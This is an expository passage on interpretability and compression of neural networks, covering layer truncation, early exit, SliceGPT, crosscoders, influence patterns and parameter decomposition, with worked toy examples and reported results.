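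The cut can also be much earlier. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), removing up to the last 31% of layers before this training caused a negligible loss in performance, and models were still effective without the last 84%. If every block takes the same amount of computation, these cuts reduce the blocks' computation for each text by 31% and 84%. Such large cuts are possible partly because the model no longer has to predict the next token, and because the training can adapt the new last layer.

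"Truncated" can also refer to the embedding. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) kept only 512 numbers of each vector, and five models retained 94% to 98% of their search performance. Shorter vectors take less space to store and less compute to compare, but producing them still requires running the whole network.

Early exit keeps the whole model but stops partway when the answer already seems clear. After a layer, the program converts the current vector into probabilities, as the logit lens does. In the version that Yom Din and colleagues tested, it stops if the gap between the two highest probabilities exceeds

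0.9·λ + 0.1·exp(−4i/N)

Here i is the token's position in the text, N is the average length of a text, and λ controls how confident the model must be before it stops. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.55 at the start and falls to about 0.45. If the probabilities are 55% for "Paris" and 45% for "Rome", the gap of 0.10 is below the threshold and the model continues. If they are 97% and 3%, the gap is 0.94 and the model stops.

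Yom Din and colleagues set the rule so that the early answer matched the full model's 95% of the time. Reading the vectors directly saved an average of 1.4 of GPT-2's 24 layers and 3.5 of BERT's 24. With their linear map to the last layer, the savings rose to 3.3 layers (13.8%) for GPT-2 and 4.8 layers (20%) for BERT.

Counting the layers skipped by stopping early leaves out the computation needed to check whether to stop. In this version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so computing all the logits takes about 51 million multiplications, while the weights of one block require only about 12.6 million. A program that checked after every layer would therefore do more work than it saved, so it needs a simpler test or fewer checks. Stopping early also leaves out vectors that attention needs for later tokens. If one token stops at layer 15 and the next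 continues to layer 20, the model won't have computed the first token's vectors for the later layers.

Newer models may offer less opportunity to leave out layers. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that they have less redundancy between layers and are less suited to early exit. Larger models are generally better suited to it than smaller ones, but further training tends to make a model less suited.

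### Rotating before deleting

Removing coordinates from the residual stream makes every block narrower. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream before deleting coordinates. The researchers had planned to compare this method with deleting the coordinates with the smallest values without rotating first, but perplexity rose into the thousands after they deleted just a few. For example, deleting either coordinate of the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) loses half of each vector's squared length. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns them into about (1.41, 0), (2.83, 0) and (4.24, 0), so deleting the second coordinate loses nothing.

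SliceGPT runs sample texts through the model and rotates the stream so that its coordinates follow the directions in which the vectors are largest. It then deletes the coordinates along which the vectors are smallest, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation alone leaves the model's outputs unchanged, for the same reason that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's random rotation did. Because the best rotation differs from block to block, the method adds a matrix to each skip connection to convert from one block's rotation to the next.

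Removing 25% in this way preserved 99% of OPT 66B's average score on five multiple-choice tasks, 96% of Llama-2 70B's and 87% of Phi-2's. Brief retraining raised the figure for Llama-2 70B to 99% and for Phi-2 to 90%. On smaller graphics chips, Llama-2 70B's time per token multiplied by the number of chips fell from 1,764 to 1,075 milliseconds, which is 61% of the original, although the paper prints 64%. Most of the gain came from needing five chips instead of seven. Multiple-choice scores can hide damage to reasoning, and Llama-2 70B's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 4.60.

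The smallest direction is not always the least useful one. The example network's hidden layer is an extreme case. Its smallest direction, about (0.45, −0.84, −0.29), accounts for only 3% of the total squared size of the hidden vectors, but it points almost the same way as the head's weights, (1, −2, 0). Deleting it changes the outputs from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to about 0, 0.04, 0.67 and 0.51, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Deleting z3, which accounts for 22%, changes nothing. Su and colleagues' method for choosing layers takes this into account by combining the error left after a repair with the gradient of the loss:

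score = sum over tokens of (gradient · error)²

An error matters only if it lies in a direction that affects the loss. The method can rank possible runs of layers with one forward and backward pass through the full model.

### Smaller but not simpler

Leino and colleagues conclude that a few influential units can summarise how a network treats a class. This is true in that the layer's other units aren't needed to recognise the class. But each of the 41 units in the small expert still combines 25,088 values, and the layers that compute those values are as complicated as before. SliceGPT can even make a model harder to interpret, because each new coordinate mixes many old ones. Every block also has its own rotation, so using the logit lens would first require converting between the blocks' coordinates.

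A compressed model may also do its task differently from the original. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined how GPT-2 chooses which of two names completes a sentence, a task that earlier research had traced to 26 attention heads. Removing the 50% or 70% of attention heads with the smallest weights eliminated the ones that produce the answer. The remaining accuracy came from early heads and feedforward layers, which encode general language patterns that happen to favour the right name. Studying only the pruned model would therefore reveal little about how the full model does the task.

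## Whether layers are the right places to divide a network

Most of the methods so far treat a unit or a layer as a meaningful part of the network that one can read, score or remove. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) question this, because the parts designers build, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, need not match the mechanisms a network learns. If they don't match, we have to find the network's real parts before we can explain it.

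Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, though the evidence is strongest for neurons. Sharkey and colleagues are more cautious in their claims about layers, but they cite work suggesting that some representations span several layers. They add that experiments on single layers indicate that a layer is too coarse to isolate a mechanism reliably.

A small change to the example network creates this problem. Since z2 always equals ReLU(z1 − 1), a second layer can compute it from the result of the first:

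r = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = r − 2·ReLU(r − 1)

The outputs are still 0, 1, 1 and 0. A cut between the two layers is valid, because the inputs affect the output only through r. But r only counts the active inputs, and its average is 1 whether the answer is yes or no, so a linear probe for "exactly one" has an R² of 0 there. The network counts before the cut and applies a correction after it, and neither step does the task alone.

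### Features shared across layers

One alternative is to replace units with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a layer's representation as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active for any input. It can have many more directions than the layer has units, because networks seem to store extra concepts in overlapping directions.

Training a separate autoencoder on each layer produces many duplicate features, since a feature in the residual stream can persist through many layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present in five successive layers and combine into a third, which is present in the last three. Separate autoencoders would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features instead of three.

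Their crosscoder learns one list of features, c, for all layers. If r_l is the residual stream after layer l, then

c = ReLU(E_1·r_1 + E_2·r_2 + … + b)

approximation of r_l = D_l·c + b_l

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the approximations accurate while keeping most features at zero. Each feature has its own direction in every layer, so it can change direction from one layer to the next and still count as the same feature.

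On a model with 18 layers, a crosscoder had a clearly lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, which is good evidence that the layers share a lot of structure. However, when training budgets were large, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and weaker in the layers around it. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance but still drifted substantially, which may be one reason why concept vectors from different layers can be inconsistent.

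When a feature grows over several layers, one layer may compute it and the next may only amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that skipping the intermediate steps probably gives a causal account that differs from the model's actual mechanism.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, doubt that crosscoder features really span layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. The average feature was spread over more than seven layers, judged by the size of the weights in D. They then hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and measured how much each feature's activation changed. By this measure, the average feature depended on only about two layers. The crosscoders also reconstructed the layers less accurately than separate autoencoders did. For Gemma 2 2B, the mean squared error was 3.29 for the crosscoder and 1.58 for the autoencoders.

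The two measures of spread can both be right. If a feature is present in all eight layers, the crosscoder can detect it from one or two of them but still has to reproduce it in all eight. The low figure therefore describes how the crosscoder detects features, while the model may represent them more widely.

The proposed remedy ties the weights for different layers together and hides random layers during training. It cut the reconstruction error by 25% to 50% and roughly doubled the number of layers that features depended on. The increase in layers is partly a direct result of the training objective, which penalises features that rely on a single layer.

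### Following paths through the layers

Influence patterns keep the model's own parts and trace how an input affects the output through them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, extended influence from single units to sequences of them. For a pattern π that passes through the nodes π1, π2, π3 and so on, the influence is

I(π) = average of (∂π2/∂π1 · ∂π3/∂π2 · …)

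In the two-layer example, r reaches the output through a skip connection and through the second ReLU. At the input (1,1), the influence of x1 is +1 through the skip connection and −2 through the second ReLU. These sum to −1, the ordinary gradient. A single score for r would show only this sum, not the two opposing effects.

BERT has too many paths to list, so the researchers used a greedy search. For each input word, the search first picks the token position in each layer that preserves the most influence. It then picks the attention head or skip connection that carries the most influence between each position and the next. The tasks included choosing between "is" and "are" and classifying the sentiment of short texts. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the paths, although each step offered only one skip connection and at least eight heads. Attention weights alone would therefore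 miss much of these paths.

To test the paths, Lu and colleagues kept only the selected positions in each layer and set the others to zero. Accuracy on the seven tasks was 96% to 100%. Choosing the same number of positions separately in each layer gave 71% to 95% with conductance and 49% to 71% with influence. These results favour following connected paths over ranking positions separately in each layer.

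The test is less convincing as evidence of how BERT normally works. On three tasks, the reduced model beat the full one, by 99% to 73% in one case. The search selects paths that favour the correct answer, so it can leave out those that cause BERT's mistakes. The selected positions also carried only 22% to 33% of the positive influence in the grammar tasks. Keeping only the selected heads and skip connections as well reduced accuracy to between 56% and 89%.

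### Splitting the weights

Crosscoders describe activations, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that mechanisms act on activations through the network's weights. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights themselves. The method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as

W = U_1·V_1ᵀ + U_2·V_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part measures its input along one direction, V, and adds a multiple of another direction, U, to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) calls V the direction a part reads and U the direction it writes. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Another network estimates how necessary each part is at each token position, from 0 to 1.

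Training favours decompositions where each input needs few parts and the rest can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output. It tests random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones.

Testing combinations matters because parts can cancel, as z1 and z2 do in the original example network. For the input (1,1), removing both of their output weights, 1 and −2, leaves the output at 0. Removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as necessary. For (0,1), z2 is 0, so the weight −2 can be removed without changing the output.

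Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 possible parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these were necessary at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicted text without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

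| Parts used | Loss | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unnecessary parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only parts scored above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only parts scored above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The parts together reproduce the model well, but the short explanation, which uses only the necessary parts, reproduces it much less well. For comparison, Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. That experiment replaced a single layer of a much larger model, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

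Damaging combinations also remain, so a part labelled unnecessary can still matter. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

The method's advantage is clearest in attention, where its parts typically span several heads. The researchers also used it to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. However, each part belongs to one weight matrix, so finding a mechanism that spans layers still requires grouping parts or tracing how they interact. The method is also limited by the compute it needs, which *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen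 set of inputs.

### Do networks come apart at all?

These methods assume that a network has separable parts. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, turn this assumption into a test for classifiers. They build one smaller network for each class and predict the class whose network gives the highest score. The decomposition has to agree with the original network near its decision boundaries, where a small change to the input can change the predicted class, because differences there might not show up in overall accuracy.

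In the experiments, the decomposition could disagree with the original on at most 10% of the boundary inputs, which were the 20% with the smallest gap between the two highest scores. Each component had to drop at least 30% of the original's units, and no two could overlap by more than half:

overlap = (units in both components) / (units in either component)

The overlap limit rules out the trivial solution of using nearly the same network for every class. The components from one pruning method differed from the original network on only 1% of boundary inputs, but they overlapped by 99%.

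BERT passed when it sorted texts into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a largest overlap of 36%. It failed when it sorted news into four categories, with 21.3% disagreement. The image classifiers ResNet-34 and DeiT-small also failed on CIFAR-10, because their components either disagreed with the original too often or overlapped too much.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be divided into separate parts, but that vision models often can't. The evidence is thin, since the language transformers passed on only one of two tasks and the vision models were tested on a single image dataset. The search also selected only whole units or channels and left the weights fixed. A different search might succeed where this one failed, especially if it changes the coordinates first.

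*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) provides evidence for the claim in its title. Suppose one task needs the number p, another needs q, and a layer's two units hold p + q and p − q. Removing either unit harms both tasks. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to p and another proportional to q, and either can then be removed without affecting the task that needs the other.

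The researchers looked for such separations in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They focused on two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. To score a separation, they removed one group of coordinates at every time step and checked whether this impaired performance on only the intended task, then repeated the test with the other group. A higher score means a cleaner separation.

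| Coordinates | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function. The tanh network showed no separation in its original units, but a rotation revealed one. This result is strong evidence that computations can be separate even when individual units mix them. It also fits with slices, which leave the choice of coordinates open.

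Saha and colleagues report similar separations between content and style in image models, and between grammar and meaning in language models. The evidence for these is weaker because they tested whether each group of coordinates placed the right examples close together, but did not remove the groups and measure the effect on behaviour. The groups may be easy to separate even if the head always uses them together. A flexible map can also create a misleading separation, although the researchers report control experiments against this.

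### What remains exact

The equation f = g ∘ h holds at every valid cut, even if a mechanism spans the cut. It requires no training and does not imply that a layer is a natural part of the network. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, replaces z with an approximation ẑ, so the head computes g(ẑ) instead of g(z). Sharkey and colleagues note that part of the approximation error is predictable from z, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some structure. Parameter decomposition can keep the weights exact by including the remainder Δ, but an explanation based on a few parts still omits the rest.

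Dividing a network at a layer is exact, but some of the methods used there are not. A probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation, and an ablation can create values that never occur when the network runs normally. The objection also applies fully to anyone who uses a score for one unit or layer to claim that a mechanism is located there.

A cut shows the state of the computation at one point, and different mechanisms can produce the same state. In the two-layer example, replacing ReLU(x1 + x2) with ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) would leave r unchanged for all four inputs, so no analysis of r on those inputs could distinguish the two versions. Comparing the weights would reveal the difference, as would testing the input (−1, 1), for which r is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second.

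Cutting a network in two places narrows the search for a mechanism. If the mechanism spans layers 10 to 14, cutting before layer 10 and after layer 14 gives the exact division f = g ∘ m ∘ h, with the whole mechanism inside m. But m also contains everything else those layers compute, and separating the mechanism from the rest requires one of the approximate methods.
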